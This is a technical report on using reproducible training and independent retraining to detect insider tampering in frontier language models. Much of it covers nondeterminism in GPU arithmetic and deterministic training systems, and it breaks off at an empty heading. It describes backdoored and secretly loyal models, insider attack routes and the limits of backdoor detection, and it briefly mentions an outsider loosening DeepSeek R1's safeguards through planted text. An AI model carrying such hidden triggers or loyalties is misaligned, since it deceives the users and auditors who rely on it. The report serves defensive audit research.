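# Reproducible Training and Independent Retraining as Evidence Against Tampering in Frontier AI Models

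## How re-running a training run can count as evidence against tampering

Reproducible training means recording how a team trained an AI model in enough detail that someone else can repeat the computation and compare the results. Independent retraining means building another model for the same purpose with separately chosen people, code, data or random seeds. Either can provide evidence of whether an insider secretly altered a model during development. This matters most when several companies or governments develop one large model together, because each partner depends on work by the others' employees that it did not observe.

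The trainer is the team that carried out the run being examined. The auditor is a second party that repeats all or part of the run and compares the results. Tampering is a deliberate, undisclosed change to the data, code, randomness, computation or weights that alters the resulting model. Honest bugs are not tampering, and neither are disclosed design choices that one of the partners dislikes.

### What happens in a training run

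A large language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Software splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the tokens that actually come next.

The adjustment happens in steps. In one step, a cluster of accelerators (chips built for this kind of arithmetic) processes a batch, which is a set of token sequences. The software computes the loss, a single number for how badly the model predicted the batch, and then the gradient, which gives for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose. The optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into new weights. In its simplest form it subtracts a small multiple of the gradient:

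new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate follows a schedule over the run. Common optimizers, such as Adam, also keep running averages of past gradients and their squares, so each update depends on earlier batches as well as the current one.

Some choices in training are random, such as the starting values of the weights and the order of the documents. Computers make these choices using a pseudo-random generator, which produces a sequence of numbers from a starting number called the seed. Anyone with the same generator and seed gets the same sequence.

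Everything that the next step depends on makes up the training state: the weights, the optimizer's running averages, the position in the schedule, the state of the random generator and the place in the data. If S(t) is the training state before step t and B(t) is the batch, then a step is

S(t+1) = F(S(t), B(t))

where F stands for the code and settings. A whole run is F applied over and over. A checkpoint is a saved copy of S(t). Engineers save checkpoints so that they can resume after a hardware failure, and the same files allow an auditor to start in the middle.

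Developers usually train a model in two phases. Pre-training, the longer phase, uses trillions of tokens of text and code. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or agent, using example answers and reinforcement learning, in which a scoring process rewards the model's better outputs.

Suppose a consortium trains a model with 1 trillion parameters (weights) on 20 trillion tokens. The model is dense, meaning that every token passes through all the parameters. A team from one member, the trainer, carries out the run in 200,000 steps of 100 million tokens each and saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. The checkpoints divide the run into 2,000 stretches of 10 billion tokens, each 0.05% of the total. Another member wants to know whether anyone on the trainer's side altered the model.

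### Where an insider could intervene

Poisoned training data are the most common route in the published attack literature, according to Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. This is the final report of TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, ran on hidden manipulation of AI models. Outsiders can reach pre-training data by publishing text on the open web. Post-training data come mostly from private sources, so an attacker there usually needs inside access, as Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity*, a report for the think tank IAPS.

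An insider can also change the code, including the settings and the definition of the network's architecture. Reese and colleagues consider architecture changes comparatively easy to find, since a recipient can read the network definition and ask why it differs from well-known designs. The rest of the training code has no such standard for comparison. Their report also mentions an intern at ByteDance who, according to a Chinese news source cited by Reuters, sabotaged model training by manipulating code. Few details of the case are public.

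Choosing the random seed is a subtler way to tamper with a run. The seed should be arbitrary, but someone who can pick it after seeing what each candidate produces has some influence over the result without changing any data or code.

The computation itself may differ from what the data and code specify. Someone with access to the cluster might change the weights at one step or feed in a batch other than the one on record, so that the record no longer matches the actual run.

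Finally, an attacker can tamper with the finished weights, since published methods can change a model's behaviour by editing them directly, without further training. Banerjee and Aarne think that crude tampering of this kind is easy to spot, because it leaves visible traces in the weights or a sudden jump in the loss relative to saved checkpoints. They worry more that an attacker could train a compromised model separately and substitute it for the real one.

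It is hard to say how often any of this happens. Reese and colleagues write that their tests of models from public repositories found no coordinated attacks, and that hidden triggers have not turned up in the wild. Banerjee and Aarne hold that attacks are already occurring, but their main example is a demonstration by an outsider, a security researcher who loosened the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by planting text in public code repositories. They rate insider attacks "moderately likely", judging by access and motive rather than a count of cases. There are therefore almost no publicly known cases of insiders planting hidden behaviour in frontier models, and the concern is based on how much an insider could do and how hard it would be to notice afterwards.

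### Why examining the finished model leaves doubt

The simplest check would be to inspect the model and ignore how it was trained. TrojAI, a long programme that IARPA announced in 2019 and started in 2020, tried to do this. Research teams wrote detectors, and evaluators at the US standards institute NIST and elsewhere ran them on sets of models withheld from the teams. Some of the models were clean, and others contained a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a model shows only under conditions its maker chose.

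Reese and colleagues describe two kinds of detector. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It worked best on small models, with reference sets of clean and tampered models to learn from, and became less effective as models grew. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that would trigger the hidden behaviour. It takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds.

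In the round on pre-trained language models, the best detectors from four teams separated clean from tampered models perfectly. The evaluators then tried the same four detectors on a dozen further models that had not met the round's entry criteria. Results varied widely, and the worst was roughly random guessing. In a similar check on an earlier question-answering round, the median detector's score fell by less than 0.05 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A dozen models is a small sample, but it shows that a perfect score on one test set does not guarantee one on another. The report also notes that detectors easily overfit to the models they learned from, and that changes in settings such as the learning rate could disrupt them.

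Clean models also caused false alarms throughout the programme, because they sometimes learn shortcuts from their data that resemble a planted trigger. The report calls these shortcuts natural trojans. It also lists models above about seven billion parameters among the areas that TrojAI covered partly or not at all, and the consortium's model is more than 140 times that size.

Research on secret loyalties supports the same conclusion. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, such as a state or an executive of the company that built it, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. It argues that public scrutiny and market pressure may deal with loyalties that a developer admits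 to, but that hidden ones need technical defences. The experiment closest to this concern is small. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained such a loyalty into models of up to 32 billion parameters. They found that questioning the finished models rarely revealed it, while screening the training data identified planted examples even when they were a small share of the data.

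Banerjee and Aarne consider behavioural tests alone inadequate for finding backdoors, and say that analysing the weights often catches what such tests miss. They add that a comprehensive analysis is expensive in a model with hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters. A clean inspection is therefore some evidence against tampering, but nobody can say how strong that evidence is at the consortium's scale.

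TrojAI confined itself to finished models because many organisations take their models from outside suppliers and cannot see the training data or the training process. Partners in a consortium, however, can examine how the model was trained, and they can agree before the run starts that the trainer will keep a record.

### Replay, partial replay and independent retraining

Replay means repeating the recorded computation from its declared inputs (the data, code, settings and seeds listed in the record) and comparing the result with the record. For the consortium, a full replay means running all 200,000 steps again, which costs about as much as the original run. A partial replay covers only selected stretches. For example, the auditor might load the checkpoint for step 120,000, run the next 100 steps on the recorded batches, and compare the result with the recorded checkpoint for step 120,100.

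In independent retraining, a second team trains the model again with its own code, data or seeds. The resulting weights will differ from the original's even if everyone is honest, so the two models can only be compared by how they behave.

Once training is over, an operator can check the weights by computing their hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes) and comparing it with a reference. During training no stable reference exists, because the weights change at every step. Banerjee and Aarne therefore suggest deterministic, replicable training runs, open to independent audit, as a promising direction for research, though not yet a defence that developers can use. They warn that training as usually practised is not deterministic, and that auditors who cannot reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play.

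Replay can narrow down where suspicious behaviour came from, which inspection cannot do. Suppose a detector flags the consortium's model. If a full replay from the declared inputs yields the same weights, the behaviour came from those inputs, and nobody inserted it during the computation. The replay doesn't clear the model, because the behaviour may be a natural trojan or someone may have put it into the data.

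### From "the run matched" to "nobody tampered with it"

A match between the record of a training run and its replay shows only that the two computations agree. An auditor needs six further premises to conclude that nobody tampered with the model.

1. The record is complete, and the trainer fixed it in time. It contains everything the result depended on, and the trainer committed to it, for instance by publishing a hash, before learning which parts the auditor would examine. This supports the conclusion that the auditor is checking the original run and not an account composed to fit the weights.

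2. Honest execution has one checkable result. The same state and batch must lead to the same next state, or to one within a tolerance too narrow to hide a meaningful change. Only then does a match exclude alteration in the repeated steps, and only then is a mismatch a reason for suspicion. Real accelerators make this difficult, since tiny rounding differences between honest runs can grow.

3. The auditor repeated enough of the run. Without this, a match supports a conclusion about the repeated stretches and nothing wider.

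4. The auditor is independent. If the same insider can reach the auditor's machines, software or staff, the "second" result may be a copy of the first. Independence is what lets a distrustful partner rely on the comparison.

5. The declared inputs were honest. This carries the argument from "the trainer computed what the record says" to "the record contains nothing planted".

6. The model in use is the one the auditor replayed. This extends a finding about a file from the training cluster to the system that people actually query, and here the comparison of hashes does most of the work.

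Together, the first four premises imply only that the declared inputs produce these weights. They don't establish what those inputs contain, and the fifth and sixth premises need other kinds of evidence.

Two cases from the consortium show how much the evidence depends on the premises. Suppose someone changes the weights during step 120,050, so that the checkpoint for step 120,100 contains the change. An auditor who re-runs the stretch from step 120,000 gets weights that don't match that checkpoint. An auditor who starts at step 120,100 or later begins with the altered weights, so every stretch from there on matches. Only one of the 2,000 stretches reveals the change, which is why the third premise needs to be supported with numbers.

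Suppose the insider instead planted documents in the 20 trillion tokens before the run began, and the record accurately lists them along with everything else. Every premise except the fifth then holds, and a full replay of all 200,000 steps reproduces the weights to the last bit, including the backdoor.

Independent retraining needs no complete record of the first run and no single correct result. A second team that gathers its own data may also avoid documents planted in the first team's collection. But if both teams draw on the same poisoned public source, both models may carry the same flaw. Two models trained without tampering will also differ in many small ways, so a difference in behaviour is much weaker evidence of tampering than a mismatch in a re-run computation that should have given the same result. The sixth premise also applies here, because comparing against the trainer's model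 is of little use to the partners if a different model is in service.

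## Why two honest runs of the same training job can end with different weights

On real accelerators, the same training step can give slightly different weights each time it runs, even when nobody interferes, although mathematically it has only one possible result. The main cause is rounding, which varies because fast software can add the same numbers in different orders.

### Addition that depends on order

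A computer stores each number with limited digits and rounds every result to fit. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 100 + 0.4 = 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 = 100.8, which rounds to 101. Both answers follow the rules of the machine's arithmetic.

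Accelerators do the same thing in binary. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, give an example in 32-bit arithmetic: (10⁸ + 10⁻⁶) − 10⁸ comes out as 0, while 10⁸ − 10⁸ + 10⁻⁶ comes out as 10⁻⁶. In general, the computed value of a + b is

(a + b)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u

where u is about one part in 17 million for 32-bit numbers and one part in 256 for BF16, a 16-bit format common in training. The error δ depends on the two numbers being added, so regrouping a sum changes its errors.

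Training consists largely of long sums. Each entry in the product of two matrices adds up thousands of smaller products, and the gradient for one weight adds up contributions from every token in the batch (100 million tokens in the consortium's run). Engineers call such a sum a reduction and the order of its additions the reduction order. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) draws this order as a tree. Adding eight numbers as a running total takes seven additions, one after another. Adding them in pairs, then adding the resulting sums in pairs until one remains, also takes seven additions but only three rounds, because the additions within a round can happen at once. Accelerators get much of their speed from splitting sums in this way, so a tree chosen for speed also determines the last bits of the result.

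### Where the order changes

A graphics processor (GPU), the usual kind of accelerator, contains many small processors working in parallel. The order of additions is least predictable when several of these processors contribute to one total. This happens in the backward pass, the stage of a training step that computes the gradient, and particularly in attention, the operation through which each token draws information from others. Fast software lets each processor add its part to the total as soon as that part is ready, using an atomic addition, an instruction that guarantees no contribution is lost but doesn't fix the order. Small differences in timing then change the order, and with it the bits of the total, from one run to the next, even on the same chip.

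Results can also vary with the choice of kernel, the program that carries out one operation on the accelerator. When a matrix multiplication has few outputs, a kernel may split each long sum into pieces so that more processors have work, a method called split-K. A kernel that splits the sum in four adds the numbers in a different order from one that splits it in two. cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed matrix library, chooses a kernel based on the problem's dimensions, using an unpublished rule. An autotuner instead times many candidate kernels while the program runs and keeps the fastest, so its choice can change with the measurements. Even a driver update can change the bits, according to Yang and colleagues, because the driver sometimes finishes translating the kernel into machine code.

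The accelerators must then combine their partial sums over a network. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, selects a method based on message size, the number of GPUs and the shape of the network. Some methods pass a running total around a ring, while others combine totals in pairs.

The parallelism layout, meaning how the model and data are divided among accelerators, affects the order in which numbers are added. Data parallelism gives each copy of the model a different part of the batch, tensor parallelism divides individual matrix multiplications, and context parallelism divides long sequences of text. Changing the number of accelerators used for any of these changes where sums are split. If some of the consortium's machines fail at step 90,000 and the trainer continues on fewer, the gradient sums may run in a different order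 from then on.

Changing the number of GPUs can also change which documents go into each batch, which is a bigger problem than rounding. Zephon, a data loader described in PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026), keeps the global batches identical across GPU counts as long as the data recipe stays fixed. Both runs then add up contributions from the same documents, but they may add them in a different order.

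### Three kinds of sameness

"The same result" can mean three different things, and Rhyner and colleagues give each a name.

Run-to-run invariance means that repeating a run with the same configuration, on the same machine and software, gives the same bits. This is the usual sense of determinism, and it requires only that the reduction order repeat.

Parallelization invariance means that the results also stay bitwise identical when the parallel layout changes. This requires every layout to add numbers in the same order, or in a way that gives the same result. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, achieved this for tensor parallelism in inference (running a finished model) by making additions within and across GPUs follow the same tree-shaped order.

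Hardware invariance means that accelerators from different vendors produce the same bits. Fixing the order of operations isn't enough to achieve this, because vendors round intermediate results differently in low-precision matrix multiplication. Bitwise reproducibility is a broader term for any case in which different machines produce identical bits. CertiSum offers all three invariances for one 4-bit number format. OPEN-1B, another 2026 project, also works across hardware but is much slower.

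An auditor who reruns part of the training on the trainer's own cluster, with the software unchanged, needs only determinism. An auditor using a smaller cluster also needs the result to stay the same when the computation is laid out differently across the hardware.

### How a difference in the last bit grows

Each step starts from the weights that the previous one left behind, so a rounding difference carries over. Take a single weight under the simplest update rule, with learning rate η. Suppose two honest runs hold the values w and w + d, where d is tiny. Their gradients differ by about h × d, where h is the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast the slope itself changes. After one step the difference is

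new d ≈ (1 − ηh) × d

plus any fresh rounding error. If the loss curves gently upwards, the factor lies between 0 and 1 and the two runs move closer together. If it curves downwards, h is negative, the factor exceeds 1 and the difference grows. It also grows, flipping sign each time, if the upward curve is so sharp that ηh exceeds 2. A large model has an enormous number of directions in which its weights can move, and it only takes a few of the growing kind to pull two runs apart. At an invented growth rate of 1% a step, a difference of one part in ten million would become as large as the weight itself after about 1,600 steps. In practice the growth would vary and eventually level off.

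Low-precision formats can turn small discrepancies between runs into large ones through rounding. In MXFP4, the 4-bit format that CertiSum uses, blocks of 32 numbers share a scale, and each number's magnitude must be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6 times that scale. With a scale of 1, 4.99 rounds to 4 and 5.01 rounds to 6. Rhyner and colleagues divided a model with 8 billion parameters among four GPUs instead of two and compared its next-token predictions before any training. The change altered 18 times as many predictions in MXFP4 as in BF16.

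Researchers have measured both the initial difference and its growth over a short run. Qiang and colleagues ran the same attention backward pass ten times. With atomic additions, whose order can vary between runs, the largest deviation in the gradient averaged 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ when every token could attend to every other, and 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ when tokens could attend only to earlier ones. The deviation was zero when the order of additions was fixed.

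Rhyner and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, changing the number or arrangement of GPUs every 40 steps. With ordinary MXFP4 arithmetic, the loss first differed from that of an uninterrupted one-GPU run at step 41, just after the first change, and never matched it exactly again. The gap reached 4.2% on web text and 3.0% on source code. Control runs that stopped and resumed on one GPU matched exactly, which rules out saving and loading checkpoints as the cause.

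Those percentages come from a test too limited to forecast results for a frontier model. The test covered a thousandth as many steps as the consortium's run, with batches of about 16,000 tokens and a number format that is unusually sensitive to layout. It also tracked the loss, an average over many predictions, and two models with similar losses can have quite different weights. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which runs that differed only by effects this small produced meaningfully different models, with a retrained model getting individual examples wrong that it used to get right. An auditor who repeats a whole nondeterministic run should therefore expect different final weights even if the trainer was honest.

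### Making one system repeat itself

Two runs need the same random seeds to end with identical weights, but fixing the seeds is not enough. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to the chipmaker's training software, treats seeded training and bitwise-deterministic training as separate goals and describes only seeded training as having low overhead. For bitwise determinism, engineers also have to control kernels, communication and atomic additions.

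Making a run deterministic can require many settings. vLLM's *Reproducibility* covers a set-up that pairs vLLM, a program for running language models, with NVIDIA's training software Megatron-LM. Users must turn on deterministic mode in both programs, restrict NCCL to its ring method, fix cuBLAS's working memory, forbid nondeterministic algorithms in another component, and uninstall FlashAttention-3, a widely used implementation of attention. PyTorch, a common framework for training models, has a single switch that substitutes deterministic operations and raises an error where none exists, but Yang and colleagues point out that its guarantee covers only one release on one platform.

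FlashAttention-3 has a deterministic mode that makes processors take turns. The work is like a grid in which each processor moves down its own column, adding its part to a shared total for each row. If all the processors start on the top row and must add their parts in a fixed order, most of them have to wait. This waiting is the main reason determinism reduces the throughput of the attention backward pass by up to 37.9% in tests by Qiang and colleagues.

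DASH keeps the order of additions fixed but arranges the work so that fewer processors wait. In its simplest schedule, processor 0 starts on row 0, processor 1 on row 1 and so on, and each wraps around at the bottom. The processors are always adding to different rows, and each row receives its contributions in the same order every time. Language models need a variant because their tokens draw only on earlier tokens, so the columns differ in length. For n processors and m attention heads (parallel copies of the operation), with time c to compute a cell and r to add its result, the old schedule takes roughly m·n·(c + r). The best schedule takes m·(n + 1)·(c + r)/2, about half as long when n is large.

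That estimate leaves out the time signals take to travel between processors on the chip. In some settings, the theoretically best schedule also needed more fast on-chip storage than was available, so simply processing the rows in reverse order worked better. On NVIDIA's H800, the measured speedup over FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode was at most 1.28 times. Even if that speedup applied where the 37.9% loss occurs, which Qiang and colleagues do not claim, the deterministic backward pass would still run at about 79% of the nondeterministic speed.

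The Chinese developer DeepSeek rebuilt much more of its software. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on its model of that name, traces nondeterminism in the backward pass to three main places:

- In attention, atomic additions combined the gradients. DeepSeek gave each processor a separate buffer and then summed the buffers in a fixed order.
- The model sends each token to a few of many sub-networks called experts, and processors on different GPUs competed for positions in the same receiving buffer. DeepSeek fixed the order of the tokens in advance and kept the buffers apart.
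- One matrix multiplication had only 24 outputs and needed split-K to run fast. The new kernel writes out each partial sum separately, and a second kernel adds them in a fixed order.

DeepSeek also replaced cuBLAS throughout with its own matrix library and dropped split-K in most other places, so that a token's result would stay the same wherever the token sits in a batch. cuBLAS could not guarantee this.

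### Why the reported costs differ so much

*DeepSeek-V4* describes these kernels as having "minimal performance overhead" but gives no percentage. For Megatron Core, the core library in NVIDIA's training software, Rhyner and colleagues list a 2% overhead, citing an NVIDIA blog post of October 2026. In the consortium's run, 2% would be enough time for 4,000 extra steps. Both descriptions come from the companies that built the software, and they seem hard to reconcile with a loss of up to 37.9%.

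Much of the gap disappears once it is clear what each figure measures. The 37.9% refers to one operation, and the 2% to training as a whole. If an operation takes a share p of each step, and determinism makes it take s times as long, the whole step takes

1 + p(s − 1)

times as long. A 37.9% loss of throughput means s = 1/0.621, or about 1.61. If the attention backward pass took 10% of the step, the step would become about 6% longer, and with a share of 3% it would become less than 2% longer. The share rises with the length of the text sequences, because standard attention compares every token with every other. When Qiang and colleagues timed whole transformer blocks, the repeating units of a language model, DASH made three language models 2–10% faster than the older deterministic method, at sequence lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

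Most other operations in large-scale training can be made deterministic without slowing them much. With large batches, a matrix multiplication has enough separate outputs to keep the processors busy without split-K. Normalization and the forward pass of attention usually complete each sum within one group of threads, in the same order every time. Inference often handles far fewer tokens at once, so enforcing determinism slows it more. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* addressed why language models can answer the same question differently even when they always choose the likeliest token. Yang and colleagues report that its replacement kernels had about 20% lower matrix-multiplication throughput than cuBLAS.

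How much a deterministic mode slows training also depends on the engineering behind it. In work on small medical models, *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) reports that rewriting the only nondeterministic layer added about 1% to training time, and cites 20–30% for PyTorch's global switch. These models are far from frontier scale, but they illustrate how much time a targeted fix can save over a general-purpose setting. Compilers may reduce the slowdown further. Yang and colleagues made the compiler for Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels, combine values in a balanced-tree order. Of the 27 kernels they tested, 19 ran within 10% of their speed with an unconstrained order, and five exceeded that speed.

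### Whether determinism is becoming normal practice

Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, write that industry increasingly adopts deterministic training as "a standard practice". They offer no survey, but other evidence supports the claim. Google's 2022 paper on PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model, already described restarting from a checkpoint and getting identical results. NVIDIA and AMD now document deterministic modes, and DeepSeek designed its kernels to be deterministic. In *OpGuard*, a collaboration between the University of Michigan and ByteDance, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues use bitwise comparison to debug production training runs. Developers therefore have a reason unrelated to audits to accept the overhead of deterministic training, since they cannot otherwise easily tell a software bug from rounding noise.

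These examples come from a few well-resourced companies, and they don't refute Banerjee and Aarne's warning that training as usually practised is not deterministic. Developers also assemble training systems from many independently built parts, and a single part that adds numbers in a varying order can make two runs end with different weights.

*Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports a clear case of this, though in inference rather than training. On NVIDIA's GH200 hardware, a repeat within the same process matched the original bit for bit at only 30% of positions in the text. PyTorch's deterministic mode did not help. The cause was one attention routine in NVIDIA's cuDNN library, and disabling it made every position match across processes and machines, with no loss of speed.

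Determinism is as fragile as the objection claims, but the same case shows that the fault is easy to detect and sometimes easy to fix. A trainer can run a step twice, compare hashes of the two resulting states, and search for the cause if they differ. The trainer and auditor could do this together before the consortium's run begins and again after every software update. Passing the test doesn't guarantee that all 200,000 steps will reproduce exactly, since a new batch shape or a restart on fewer machines may bring in a kernel that the test never used.

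The auditor faces a harder problem because most of these efforts aim only at run-to-run invariance. The auditor can expect to match the trainer's deterministic run exactly only on a cluster with the same chips, layout and software. For many partners, the only such cluster they could use would be the trainer's own, and the insider they are worried about may also have access to it.

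## Replaying a run on a different cluster or another vendor's accelerators

An auditor who wants to avoid the trainer's cluster may have to use a different layout, a different chip or both. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the chip changes the result. They computed the dot product of (65504, 1, −65504, 1) and (1, 0.001, 1, 0.001), which is exactly 0.002. NVIDIA's A100 returned 0.0020 and NVIDIA's L40S returned 0.

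Researchers have tried four ways around this:

- make every machine follow one order of additions and one set of rounding rules
- have the trainer record how it rounded, so that the auditor can copy it
- compute the sums exactly, so that their order stops mattering
- emulate the trainer's chip in software on the auditor's machine

All of the methods except emulation change the trainer's software and how the original run computes, so the partners have to agree on them before training starts.

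### One order of additions on every machine

*Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps, Gensyn's library of reproducible operations. Every operation returns the same bits on CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. RepOps adds the numbers in each sum in the same order on all hardware, even when another order would be faster on a particular chip.

Chips also differ in smaller details of arithmetic, which RepOps has to standardise. Many can compute a × b + c with one fused instruction that rounds once, or with two instructions that each round. On a machine with three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 comes out as 0 if the machine rounds the product first (1.0201 becomes 1.02), and as 0.0001 if it doesn't. Compilers can use either form, so RepOps forbids the fused one. Chips also differ in how they handle subnormals, which are numbers so close to zero that the format can store them only with reduced precision.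 Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default, so RepOps replaces them with zero everywhere. Division can also differ in the last bit. To divide a list of numbers by 6, NVIDIA's software multiplies each number by a rounded value of 1/6, while an ordinary processor divides directly, so RepOps-based training multiplies on both.

Random numbers need more care, since two runs that draw different numbers separate at once. The same seed produces different sequences on an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU. On an NVIDIA GPU, the sequence can also depend on how the software divides the work among threads. The usual kind of generator keeps a running state that every draw changes. A counter-based generator has no such state and computes the number at position i directly:

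value(i) = G(seed, i)

where G is a fixed scrambling function. Any machine can compute any position, in any order, and get the same number. This suits partial replay, because an auditor who starts at step 120,000 can produce that step's random numbers without repeating the earlier draws. It also makes stochastic rounding reproducible. That technique rounds each number up or down at random, in proportion to its distance from the two neighbours, and engineers often use it to keep low-precision training stable.

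Which convention is chosen matters less than whether everyone follows it. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses fused instructions throughout, which RepOps avoids. Its order of additions depends only on the dimensions of the matrices. In seven test cases, the outputs matched bit for bit across three generations of NVIDIA chips, the A100, L40S and H100. When the multiplication used NVIDIA's own library, none of the seven matched on all three chips. The work covers only the linear layers (the large matrix multiplications) of models that have already been trained.

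To get this agreement, Cooper and colleagues avoided Tensor Cores, NVIDIA's specialised circuits for matrix multiplication, because NVIDIA does not document how these circuits add numbers internally and the behaviour changes between generations. But according to Badash and colleagues, Tensor Cores are at least ten times as fast as the general-purpose circuits for some calculations. Anyone who wants to train a large model with a fixed order of addition therefore has to find some way of using them.

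### OPEN-1B

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) report a complete pre-training run built on RepOps. The model has 1.61 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. The run used six nodes (servers) with eight NVIDIA H100s each and lasted 29.5 days. Training took 27.8 of those days, and failures and repairs took the rest. Gensyn published the pre-training data, a checkpoint every 100 steps, a hash for every step, the training code and a program for replaying steps.

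All nine authors work at Gensyn, which has a commercial interest in such checks. Gensyn runs a market where customers can rent computing power from anyone, "from data centers to Macbooks", so it needs a way to verify the work of suppliers it has no reason to trust.

Replaying a training step on other hardware first requires feeding it the same documents. OPEN-1B's data loader therefore defines a single stream of text before dividing it among machines. One pseudo-random generator picks which source (web pages, code, mathematics) supplies the next document, and others shuffle the files within each source and the documents within each file. The loader joins the chosen documents end to end and cuts the result into windows of 4,097 tokens. The windows depend only on the seed and the list of files, and the number of GPUs affects only which GPU processes which window. In the main phase, each step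 uses the same 288 small batches of four windows, however many GPUs there are. With 48 GPUs, each processes six batches, and with 24, each would process twelve.

To replay a step on one device, the auditor's program plays the part of all 48 GPUs in turn:

1. It loads the training state and rebuilds the step's 288 small batches from the stream.
2. It computes the gradients for the first GPU's six batches, one after another, and adds them up.
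3. It does the same for the other seven GPUs of that node, adds each result to a running total in numerical order, and multiplies the total by 1/8.
4. It repeats this for the other five nodes and combines the six node totals in the order that the cluster used: ((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + (5 + 6).
5. It multiplies by 1/6, lets the optimizer update the weights, and compares the hash of the new state with the published one.

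While it waits, the program merges two totals as soon as they cover equal numbers of nodes, much like carrying a digit in binary counting. It therefore does not have to store all the node totals.

The cluster must add numbers in an order that one device can follow. NVIDIA's communication library doesn't guarantee this. When Gensyn added the same numbers on a single device, the result matched the library's to within about one part in 10¹¹, but not bit for bit. Gensyn therefore wrote its own version, which first moves all the pieces of a sum to the GPU that will add them, without doing any arithmetic, and then adds them in numerical order.

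On one node, the software processed 42,100 tokens a second without hashing, or about 5,300 per GPU. At that rate, an auditor with a single H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay one main-phase step of 4.7 million tokens, and about 2.4 years to replay the whole run. Gensyn proposes splitting the work among many auditors, each certifying a few steps. Because it published checkpoints only every 100 steps, an auditor checking step 50,050 would presumably have to start at step 50,000 and work forward, which would take an H100 about half a day.

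It isn't clear that anyone outside Gensyn has replayed the run. Donaghy and colleagues don't say how many steps outsiders have replayed, and no independent replay seems to have been published. Gensyn trained the model in seven segments, each restarting from an earlier checkpoint, and confirmed that the hashes of the repeated steps matched. But the run used 48 GPUs throughout, so these restarts mostly show that one cluster could reproduce its own results. Rhyner and colleagues, who compare OPEN-1B with their own system, point out that it is said to work on any number of devices, but that no replay on a different number is reported. The claim that matters most to an outside auditor is therefore supported only by the system's design and Gensyn's word.

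Donaghy and colleagues describe RepOps as proprietary, even though they release the training code. If trainer and auditor both depend on one company's library, a hidden flaw in it will produce the same wrong answer twice, and the hashes will match. With a published specification of every operation, an auditor could write a second version and avoid this dependence. Running that version would also be a harder test of the claim than running Gensyn's program on another machine.

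### What reproducibility cost OPEN-1B

Donaghy and colleagues timed the same model and data in ordinary PyTorch, with no attempt at reproducibility:

| Nodes | PyTorch, tokens per second | OPEN-1B's software, tokens per second | PyTorch's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 | 42,100 | 6.8 times |
| 2 | 534,000 | 82,700 | 6.5 times |
| 4 | 923,000 | 159,700 | 5.8 times |
| 6 | 1,136,000 | 217,500 | 5.2 times |

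PyTorch would probably keep more of its lead as size increases on a frontier cluster, where networks are fast. The nodes in this test communicated over a slow network, which held PyTorch back more because its computation finished sooner. The figures also leave out hashing, which took about six seconds of every step. With hashing on, as in the real run, six nodes processed 169,400 tokens a second, about 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. Gensyn expects to remove most of the hashing time by computing the hashes on the GPUs.

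The slowdown would have been worse without 8-bit integers. In BF16, the reproducible software ran 12.2 times slower than PyTorch on one node. OPEN-1B instead rounds the inputs of its linear layers to 8-bit integers, multiplies them on Tensor Cores and accumulates the products as 32-bit integers. Integer addition has no rounding, so the order of additions cannot affect the total unless it overflows. The forward pass cannot overflow, because its longest sum has 5,632 products of at most 128 × 128 each, which total at most about 92 million, and a 32-bit integer can hold over two billion.

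After 400 billion tokens of training in such coarse numbers, the model's loss differed by about 0.2 nats from that of the PyTorch version, trained in BF16 on the same data in the same order. A gap of 0.2 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms) means that the probabilities the models typically gave the correct next token differed by about 18%. The two runs differed in both number format and software, so the comparison can't separate their effects, though the format is the likelier cause. The integers also made training less stable at first. In one early attempt, rounding in the attention code wiped out part of the gradient, and the engineers had to find a fix that gave the same bits on every chip.

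OPEN-1B has an average benchmark score of 25.4, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. OLMo 2 1B was trained on ten times as many tokens, so the scores are weak evidence about reproducibility itself. They do show the effect of a fivefold slowdown on a developer with a fixed budget, who has to train the model on far less text.

### Recording the trainer's rounding decisions

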